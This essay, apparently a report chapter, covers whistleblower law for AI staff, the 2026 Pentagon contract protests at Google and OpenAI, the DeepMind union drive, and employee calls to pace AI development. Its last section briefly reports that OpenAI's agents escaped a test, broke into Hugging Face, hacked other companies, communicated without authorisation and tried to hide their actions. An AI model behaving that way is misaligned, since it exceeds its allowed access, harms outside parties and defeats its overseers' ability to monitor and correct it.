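### Reporting in practice

SB 53 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any director a report accuses. At OpenAI in 2023, the independent directors relied on private memos and screenshots to learn what staff thought of Altman. A working reporting channel might have given them better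 information earlier.

SB 53 does not specify who should run the channel. If the company's lawyers run it, Ruth may reasonably wonder whose interests they will protect. If only a dozen people could have seen her test result, executives may be able to guess who reported it, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. Ruth needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore lose her anonymity and have no legal claim if the company retaliates.

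Companies disclose little about how their channels for raising concerns work. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and has published its policy on raising concerns. A published policy can help employees decide whether to speak up, but it doesn't show how many people have used the channel or what happened to them afterwards. There is little evidence on whether staff trust these channels.

Several organisations advise people before they report anything. Koch's group, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, runs a service called Third Opinion. Ruth could use it to ask independent experts anonymously whether a filter like hers was a serious problem, without revealing confidential details. Their answers would help her judge whether she has reasonable cause for concern.

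Psst, another support group, lets insiders deposit encrypted information and ask to be contacted only if others raise similar concerns. In Granovetter's terms, this helps people whose threshold is one or two. If three engineers at the same company are each unwilling to speak first, Psst can let them learn that they share concerns before any of them takes a public risk.

No employee report or lawsuit under SB 53 or the AI Act's whistleblower rules is publicly known, though some may exist. Reports to California's attorney general are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary, which will be anonymized, is not due until 2027. A company may also have fixed a problem after an internal report without telling the public.

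### Confidentiality and disclosure

Companies have good reasons to limit what employees reveal. Ruth's test results include the prompts that made the model explain how to grow a virus, and publishing them could help someone do it. Details of a security weakness could help thieves steal the model, and training methods are very valuable to competitors. Ruth might also be mistaken, since another team may already have built a better filter than the one she saw fail.

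These arguments are much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to a regulator. Under SB 53, California officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass on an employee's report. The EU directive lets employees disclose trade secrets only when doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. Companies can still worry that officials will leak what they receive, but they already give governments sensitive information about their models.

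It is less clear what Ruth may do if officials don't act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Ruth could follow every rule in SB 53 and the company could still release the model. If she went to a journalist, neither California's nor New York's law would explicitly protect her.

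An employee in Paris could go public if the authorities failed to respond properly within three months, or immediately if she reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. If a release were weeks away, she probably couldn't wait three months and would need the exception for imminent danger. The EU rule resembles the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter, which covers going public after other processes have failed.

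Press coverage has often changed companies' decisions, and more clearly than other routes have, as it did with OpenAI's exit terms and Microsoft's work for Israeli military surveillance. American law now protects some AI employees who warn an official with little power to act, but leaves them exposed if they go public.

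## Military contracts and the DeepMind union, 2026

In 2018 Google's staff objected to a single contract for labelling drone footage. Eight years later the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their general-purpose models for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks. Employees at Google and OpenAI wrote letters in protest, but both companies signed. Some of Google DeepMind's staff in London then turned to a union to pursue the demands their letters had failed to win.

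### The Pentagon's demand

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Platformer explained that Anthropic had the most to lose at first because it was the only AI contractor with models running on classified networks. Its contract excluded domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

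Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop both exclusions. The administration threatened to invoke a wartime production law against the company or label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a hostile power might exploit.

Anthropic refused. The Pentagon applied the label and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth claimed that contractors also had to drop the products from their civilian business, but he backed down. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

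The dispute was over the word "lawful". Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts to mass surveillance. Turner warned his colleagues that "all lawful purposes" would cover autonomous weapons too. A company that accepted the Pentagon's wording would therefore permit much of what Anthropic had ruled out.

Anthropic's executives decided to refuse, and there is no sign that their staff had to push them into it. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that employees are a separate check. Google and OpenAI provide a better test, because many of their employees wanted something their executives did not.

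### Protests at two rivals

Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic had. Protesting together made sense because executives at either company had little reason to refuse if they expected the other to accept. Their company would lose the work without preventing it. If both had refused, the Pentagon would have had far fewer companies to turn to.

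OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The letter had failed to keep OpenAI and Google united, though Google did not sign a deal for another two months.

At Google, Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. Employees feared that the military would use Gemini, Google's main AI model, to watch American citizens or to pilot weapons without human oversight, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic-Pentagon clash, Google employees write to company*. Dean had publicly said that mass surveillance violated the US constitution and discouraged free expression.

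In March employees of Google and OpenAI also supported Anthropic's lawsuit in an amicus brief, which lets outsiders advise a court, organised by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The signatories argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate, even though they worked for its competitors. Dean signed, and Turner was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, but they did not, although Microsoft filed one.

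The brief may have delayed Google's deal. In a passage Turner quotes, The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered its withdrawal from Maven, and the brief made them worry that it might withdraw again. Google's employees had made their company look like an unreliable supplier, which could have kept it out of classified work even if its executives wanted it.

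### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI said its contract preserved the limits Anthropic had insisted on, but some analysts found wide loopholes. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. This was a larger concession than Google's staff obtained, but it was probably due in large part to the customer boycott.

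More than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai in late April, when a deal seemed close. They asked him to keep the company's models out of all classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). They argued that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with serious harm, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set.

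Google signed anyway. Its contract states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the terms also required Google to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract seemed to offer a firmer guarantee against some domestic surveillance, but OpenAI had published less of its text, and other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

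In a memo to staff, Google said it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. It could also argue that its main competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks, as the treatment of Anthropic had shown. Hassabis told employees that the company's AI principles had not changed. He argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail.

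Under its current principles, Google weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. This standard is reasonable when the company knows what the customer will do. Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that its reviews can stop some projects. But classified networks are cut off from Google's own, so the company may never learn how the military uses Gemini there and may therefore be unable to weigh the harms.

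By early May the April letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. He said many colleagues still did not know about the contract, because Google had never announced it internally. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat.

### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's account is unusually detailed evidence of what a determined employee can do by pushing for change from within, which Hirschman called "voice", before quitting, which he called "exit". Turner was one of hundreds of research scientists at DeepMind and had no authority over contracts. He began his campaign in January 2026, after federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. He learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, and wanted it to stop. He widened his aims when the Pentagon began pressing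 AI companies.

He decided against a mass protest. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he doubted it would care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned. He thought perhaps ten people who were very hard to replace, or Dean alone, could change Pichai's mind. Dean had joined when Google had about 30 employees and was helping to lead Gemini. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

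In February Dean suggested that Turner write to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. At a conference in Paris, Turner asked Yoshua Bengio for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined. Stuart Russell agreed to seek a statement from the conference's organisers, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its director promised to poll the members, and a show of hands was almost unanimous. The association never held the poll or issued a statement.

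Turner had more success organising his colleagues. He posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He then wrote to them privately about the petition to Dean. In Granovetter's terms, the hearts identified colleagues with low thresholds, and leaving a heart was much safer than signing a letter.

Meanwhile, senior managers told him that Google would never accept the Pentagon's terms. He sent them a memo predicting that the company would, citing its government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. The memo did not persuade them. Their confidence may have harmed the campaign as much as open opposition, because people who expect a good outcome see no need to campaign for it.

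Turner used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of its terms. It had several parts:

1. The contract would forbid targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific suspects, but permit uses such as missile defence.
2. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts. Google Cloud would hold two of the seats, and a review could delay a deal by at most ten days.
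3. Pichai could overrule the reviewers, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that he had done so.
4. Google could abolish the review body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches.

Turner chose this design because of what had happened to Google's 2018 principles, which management could remove by editing a web page. His reviewers would have had no veto, and the main consequence of ignoring them would have been disclosure to the staff. He also included weaker provisions that he expected to give up in negotiations, such as a right to take disputes to Alphabet's board.

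On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take it up, and Turner does not say what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to members of their team, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Turner reminded the policy staff that the Pentagon's deadline was in July and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should see the proposal again. They never answered, and by the end of April Google had signed.

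Hassabis passed the proposal to his policy staff, who passed it on again, and it was still waiting for an assessment when the decision was made elsewhere. Nobody had rejected it on its merits, so employees had little to appeal against.

Turner's case for relying on Dean alone was weaker than it looked. He avoided relying on a group of senior researchers because Pichai might offer some of them retention bonuses of $15 million, and the coalition would collapse if a few accepted. Suppose the group has five people, each with a 70% chance of holding firm. If the threat to resign works only when all five hold firm, it succeeds about 17% of the time, so relying on one person, at 70%, is much better. But if any three resignations would hurt Google enough, the group succeeds about 84% of the time. These figures are rough because they assume that each person decides independently, which colleagues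 rarely do.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat. That is plausible, but a threat could also have failed. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon. He hoped that Google would then walk away from the deal, and perhaps form a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI.

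Hassabis had reasons to distrust formal oversight. He had tried and failed to place DeepMind under a semi-independent board, and he later said such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". OpenAI's crisis in 2023 gives that view some support, because the board did act and OpenAI's staff helped to defeat it. Turner replies that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same pressure in a crisis, with shares and friendships at stake and nobody watching. The contract's terms support Turner's argument, unless Hassabis prevented something worse.

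Turner resigned and published his account in July. He had declined an approach from OpenAI and was unemployed. No public evidence links Dean's departure in August to the Pentagon deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal. According to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), insiders counted the fight over defence contracts among the lab's troubles that summer.

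### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori had spent months raising Project Nimbus with her colleagues before Google signed with the Pentagon. Her own work was on making electricity grids more efficient, which she later called "building the nice face of the devil". According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she stopped working the day after news of the contract broke, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

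She then disclosed that her employment contract contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. She had been prepared for Google to fire her, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". OpenAI had presented its clause to employees as they left and threatened their equity if they refused. Many DeepMind employees had accepted theirs to get the job, when they had no complaint about the company and little reason to expect one.

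Liguori was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned over military work that month. Their departures led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. One employee said that even if Google could not enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

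British law already limits such clauses. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This includes information the worker reasonably believes shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. A danger can qualify even if no law has been broken, so Ruth, the hypothetical engineer whose company's model could help someone grow a virus, would have a stronger claim in London than under California's general statute. But the conditions for going to the press are much stricter than those for telling an employer or regulator, and Liguori's opinion that the race to build AI agents was "a terrible idea" might well not be protected at all.

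Google gave way within about two weeks of her resignation, though unevenly:

| Group | Position |
|---|---|
| New employees | Contracts no longer restrict criticism after they leave |
| Former employees in the UK | An executive said Google would not enforce the clause |
| Existing employees | Contracts unchanged in early November; by 1 December Google was looking at amending them |

For people already employed, the assurance is weaker than OpenAI's written releases in 2024, because a company can withdraw a statement to staff more easily than a change to a contract. It was still a concession. Liguori and her colleagues had clearly acted against management's wishes, and press coverage made their objection hard to ignore. Google also gave up very little, since it sold nothing that depended on the clause.

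### The union drive

The campaign for a union at DeepMind grew out of Google's removal of its weapons pledge in February 2025. In April or early May 2026 (accounts differ), members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. The CWU said 98% were in favour.

The 98% figure comes from a vote open only to CWU members. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted that there had been no ballot of staff in general. The union did not give the turnout or the size of its membership. If 300 of about 1,000 eligible employees were members and 200 of them voted, 98% would be 196 people, or roughly a fifth of the workforce.

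The CWU and a larger union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly. The staff wanted the company to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would not work on core products such as Gemini.

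On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions. A spokesperson told AFP that the company would not agree to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Google instead offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, and the CWU welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the offer opened a 20-working-day period, which the two sides could extend. Without an extension it would have ended in mid-June, but the unions did not apply until 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can compel an employer to recognise a union.

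Google fired the Nimbus protesters in 2024, but it did not fire the DeepMind organisers. Two of them told Steinhorn that management had been "timid", particularly after Liguori went public. They have kept their names out of the press and take inspiration from the Serbian student movement, which had no visible leaders. Dismissing one or two people is less likely to stop a campaign without visible leaders, but undecided colleagues may also trust it less.

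A change in the law has also made recruiting easier. According to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026), British unions gained a right of access to workplaces, and Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices.

### How statutory recognition works

The procedure comes from the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. It applies to employers with more than 20 workers and has five stages:

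1. The union asks the employer to recognise it for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit.
2. If they reach no agreement, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee checks, among other things, that the union has enough members in the unit, traditionally at least 10%.
3. The two sides agree on who belongs in the unit, or the committee decides.
4. The committee can recognise a union without a vote if most of the unit are already members. Otherwise it orders a secret ballot.
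5. The union wins if more people vote for it than against.

Unions used to need the support of at least 40% of the whole unit and a majority of those voting. In a unit of 1,200, the figure Steinhorn gives for DeepMind, that meant at least 480 votes. Parliament abolished the 40% requirement in the Employment Rights Act 2025, so if 500 people vote, 251 votes are now enough. The organisers still hope that more than half the office will vote, since a union that won with the support of only a fifth of the staff would have little influence in negotiations.

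No order for a ballot at DeepMind is publicly known. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that employees would vote soon in the "upcoming" election, but she did not mention an order from the Central Arbitration Committee. An order within three weeks of the application would have been quick. In a parallel case at the Wikimedia Foundation, the committee scheduled a hearing for late October just to settle who belonged in the unit, and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application involving Unite, the CWU and Google, so it does not show whether a ballot has been ordered in this case.

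Even a clear victory would give the staff limited legal rights over military work. Statutory recognition requires an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holiday. The two sides can agree to negotiate over other subjects, but the union cannot force Google to do so. If they cannot agree on how to bargain, the committee can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce. Google would then have to meet the union and consider its proposals, but would not have to accept them.

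DeepMind's lawyers rely on this limit, according to Steinhorn, and they appear to be right on the narrow legal point, since none of the four demands over military work is about pay, hours or holiday. The union could still make those demands and try to trade them against things Google must discuss. For example, it might accept a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse certain projects. It would also have regular meetings with management and a recognised body of members, neither of which the Maven protesters had.

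A British union can call a lawful strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must ballot its members, and the strike must concern a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

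By that reasoning, a strike by DeepMind's staff would probably be easier to defend in law if it demanded a right of moral refusal than if it demanded that Google cancel its Pentagon contract. But a right of refusal might achieve less. An engineer could refuse to work on Maven because Maven was a separate project. The Pentagon now uses the same Gemini models as everyone else, so a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning for students or doctors may also improve it for the military. To withhold their work from the Pentagon, many researchers would have to stop working on Gemini entirely.

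### Why 2026 ended differently from 2018

Belfield's analysis of bargaining power helps to explain why Google's staff lost in April 2026 after winning in 2018. The biggest change was in the product. In 2018 Google could drop Maven without giving up anything else, but by 2026 military use was one application of its central product.

Google also had more to fear from refusing. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, which is tiny compared with Google's annual revenue of about $400 billion. But if executives saw a one-in-ten chance that the government would retaliate and cost Google 1% of its revenue, the expected cost of refusing would rise by $400 million, to $600 million. Even if each departing researcher cost $5 million to replace, Google would have had to expect 120 resignations to match that cost. The probability is invented, but any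 serious fear of the retaliation Anthropic faced would have outweighed the handful of resignations that followed.

Ordinary engineers had become easier to replace after years of layoffs, and a former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the cuts had made organising harder. Elite researchers were scarcer than ever, which is why Turner concentrated on Dean. But few of these researchers joined in, and those who wanted to leave could cite money, a better project or a new company as their reason. Pichai had no list of star researchers who would leave if he signed but otherwise stay.

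Staff had a weaker bargaining position in 2026 than in 2018, at least until the union drive. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, the same former employee said. The company also learned to say less about military contracts. In 2018 executives defended the Maven contract at a staff meeting, which gave critics a chance to respond, but in 2026 many employees did not know there was a contract to oppose.

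Commitment is harder to compare. About 4,000 people, or 5% of the workforce, signed the Maven letter. About 1,000 signed in 2026, well under 1% of a workforce that had more than doubled. This doesn't show that support fell by as much, because some employees were afraid to sign or didn't know about the deal. DeepMind's staff also went further than their predecessors by campaigning for legal recognition of a union, which takes far more work than signing a letter.

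Employees showed their independence in 2026 at least as clearly as in 2018, by opposing their executives and the government at once. They had little effect on the military contracts, though they may have delayed Google's deal and they helped push OpenAI to revise its own. The clearest change they won was to DeepMind's employment contracts, which affects who can criticise the company but not what it sells.

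The Pentagon found substitutes even more easily than it had for Maven. OpenAI offered it an alternative to Anthropic on the day of the deadline, and xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. One more refusal would have made little difference to what the military could do, although a refusal by both Google and OpenAI might have.

The government's response also complicates the objection that such protests are undemocratic. Defenders of the Maven protest could say that Google's refusal left the Pentagon free to hire someone else. In 2026 the Pentagon had many other suppliers and punished Anthropic anyway. Officials can reasonably insist that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military conducts, but that is a reason to hire another contractor, not to threaten the first one's civilian business.

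Although Google had deleted its weapons pledge and won new military contracts, in March 2026 some Pentagon officials still hesitated to depend on the company because its employees' 2018 protest had made it withdraw.

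## Employees call for slower AI development, July–December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed people throughout the industry. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Employees had protested in the spring about who could use their companies' models, and by the end of July they were also asking how fast anyone should build new ones.

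### What the signatories asked for

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that one of their central worries was that AI systems might start designing their own successors faster than people could follow and, at the same time, have goals their developers never intended.

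The signatories wanted the US government to back an international project to create technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wanted the option of a pause later, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

They asked for tools because a company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies agree to stop training for six months, and that either could gain $10 billion by secretly continuing. If the penalty for cheating is $20 billion, a company has a financial reason to comply only if it thinks inspectors are more than 50% likely to catch it. If the chance were only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion. Better detection of hidden training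 runs therefore makes an agreement possible at penalties a government might actually impose. Some experts told Nolan they had in mind something like nuclear arms control.

The GitHub user akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 did not. A day later Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, put the total at 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. About 86% of those 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers had collected most of the signatures before publication.

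### A letter that chief executives sign

The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

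A letter that an employer endorses can hardly constrain that employer, at least at the time of publication. Anthropic had taken much the same position before its staff signed the letter. In June it published research arguing that Claude, its AI model, was already writing most of the company's code and that the world lacked the means to control the pace of that acceleration. The letter therefore shows agreement between Anthropic's staff and management, but it would be a mistake to credit the staff with bringing that agreement about.

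Executives also had their own reasons to want federal rules. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models with little explanation. Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. An executive who expects the government to intervene anyway may well prefer an agreed procedure that also applies to competitors. Signing required nothing of the companies until the government acted.

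The letter could still matter later. An executive who has publicly said the world needs a way to slow AI down will find it awkward to lobby against a bill that provides one, and 1,300 employees can point this out. Employees also learned how many people at rival companies shared their concern, which could make a riskier request easier to organise. Both effects would depend on what the staff do when they and the executives disagree.

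The size of the letter is weak evidence of how many people would go that far, because senior executives supported it, as they had supported the OpenAI staff letter of 2023. But earlier in 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" against their executives' wishes, so a letter can attract many signatures without management's support. More surprisingly, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, withheld their names despite the senior executives' support. Some may have wanted privacy, but others probably doubted that their own managers agreed with the letter.

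### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, gave up equity and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, although a competitor's agents had carried it out. His dire warnings about where the technology was heading attracted attention well outside the AI field, including from lawmakers.

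Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who research AI safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and stayed. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) calls the support he received from people still at the company "a remarkable show of internal solidarity".

Coxon's sacrifice made his warning more believable, while Hubinger and Marks could still see the company's work. This combination was new. When safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, the four current employees who backed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously.

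Anthropic could easily tolerate the two safety researchers. Its executives say that AI is dangerous, and its reputation depends partly on people believing that they mean it. Punishing the researchers for agreeing would have embarrassed the company, especially two months before it listed its shares. The episode shows that Anthropic's staff could criticise it openly on a subject where it already invited concern. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if they opposed something the company wanted badly, such as its next model.

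It is also unclear whether Coxon changed anything at Anthropic. By 12 September the company had committed to wider access for outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI would follow. His announcement came within days of the resignation, but also about two weeks after outside investigators published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in. That report would have been a good reason for both companies to widen access even if no one had resigned.

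### From resignation to slowdown calls

Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The timing makes this look like a victory for employees. They published a letter in July, one of them resigned in early September, and within weeks the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown.

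The same events would have been likely if the break-in had caused them all. The break-in prompted the letter, contributed to Coxon's resignation and embarrassed the industry in front of governments and customers. Over the summer OpenAI also learned that its agents had hacked other companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. Chief executives therefore had plenty to react to besides pressure from their staff. Coxon cannot have persuaded Amodei to support pacing, because Amodei had signed the letter more than a month before Coxon left.

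OpenAI's employees have a better claim to have influenced their company's policy. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while some of its employees publicly supported the bill. By the autumn of 2026 it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the pace of its technological progress "ultimately drives" its policy. Both explanations could be true, since the researchers saw those advances first.

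Legislators also responded, though the employees' influence on them is harder to trace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, which the employees who had campaigned for such laws are unlikely to have wanted. There is no direct evidence that the July letter shaped the bill's text.

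The proposed waiting period would have relatively little effect at today's speed, but much more if automated research sped up model building, as the signatories feared. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model and must then wait 75 days before starting the next. It would need 255 days per model and build about 29% fewer in a year. If automated research cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make each model take 105 days, and the company would build about 71% fewer than it could without the wait.

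Meanwhile the companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, it scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by roughly 14 points a year, so this gain equals about four months' progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The releases are poor evidence of a slowdown, but they do not prove that anybody broke a promise, because the companies may have trained much of both models before September.

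The one real interruption was at OpenAI, which by late October had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). In July, several outside experts had told Fortune that the break-in might have crossed the "critical" risk level at which OpenAI had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time. Whatever the pause covered, it did not prevent the November release, and it followed a string of security incidents that would have put any company under pressure to stop.

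### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. If he was right, employees who supported pacing were helping their employers secure their position, whatever they intended.

This argument has some merit. If compulsory assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with $50 million in revenue might have to close. Curi's sources close to the companies also said that, because some regulation now looked inevitable, executives had concentrated on making the rules as favourable as possible. Many employees have the same interest because they hold shares in their companies, which would presumably be worth less if new competitors caught up.

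Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading companies most. A company with a much stronger model would have to hold it back for 90 days, during which competitors without one could catch up. A power to block dangerous training would also mainly affect whoever trains the most capable systems. Legislators could further reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting small ones from the heaviest duties, as California did in SB 53.

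Coxon's case also fits the theory poorly. He gave up equity, so he stood to gain less from protecting Anthropic's position than if he had stayed quiet. This is good evidence about Coxon's motives, but it doesn't explain why a thousand other people signed a letter, since most of them gave up nothing by signing. Self-interest is a reason to examine the details of a proposed rule, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

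### Greg Brockman's second donation

The clearest case of staff changing an executive's mind that autumn concerned political funding. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It was formed in 2025 to help elect supporters of the AI industry, and it campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or limits on data centres. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised it $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

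Some of OpenAI's researchers openly criticised the group. The argument had reached senior management by 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the company's views about AI policy and politics. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal messages, describes the dispute as one that employees won. At the end of September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the remaining $25 million. He said the donation had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

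Brockman had wanted to make the donation and his staff had not wanted him to. The public's part in his reversal is less clear. Yildirim attributes the reversal to an intense backlash, and a super PAC opposed to regulation was an uncomfortable cause for an OpenAI executive to support after the company's agents had broken into another business. But Brockman announced his decision to employees, and they are more likely than voters to have caused a distraction inside the company.

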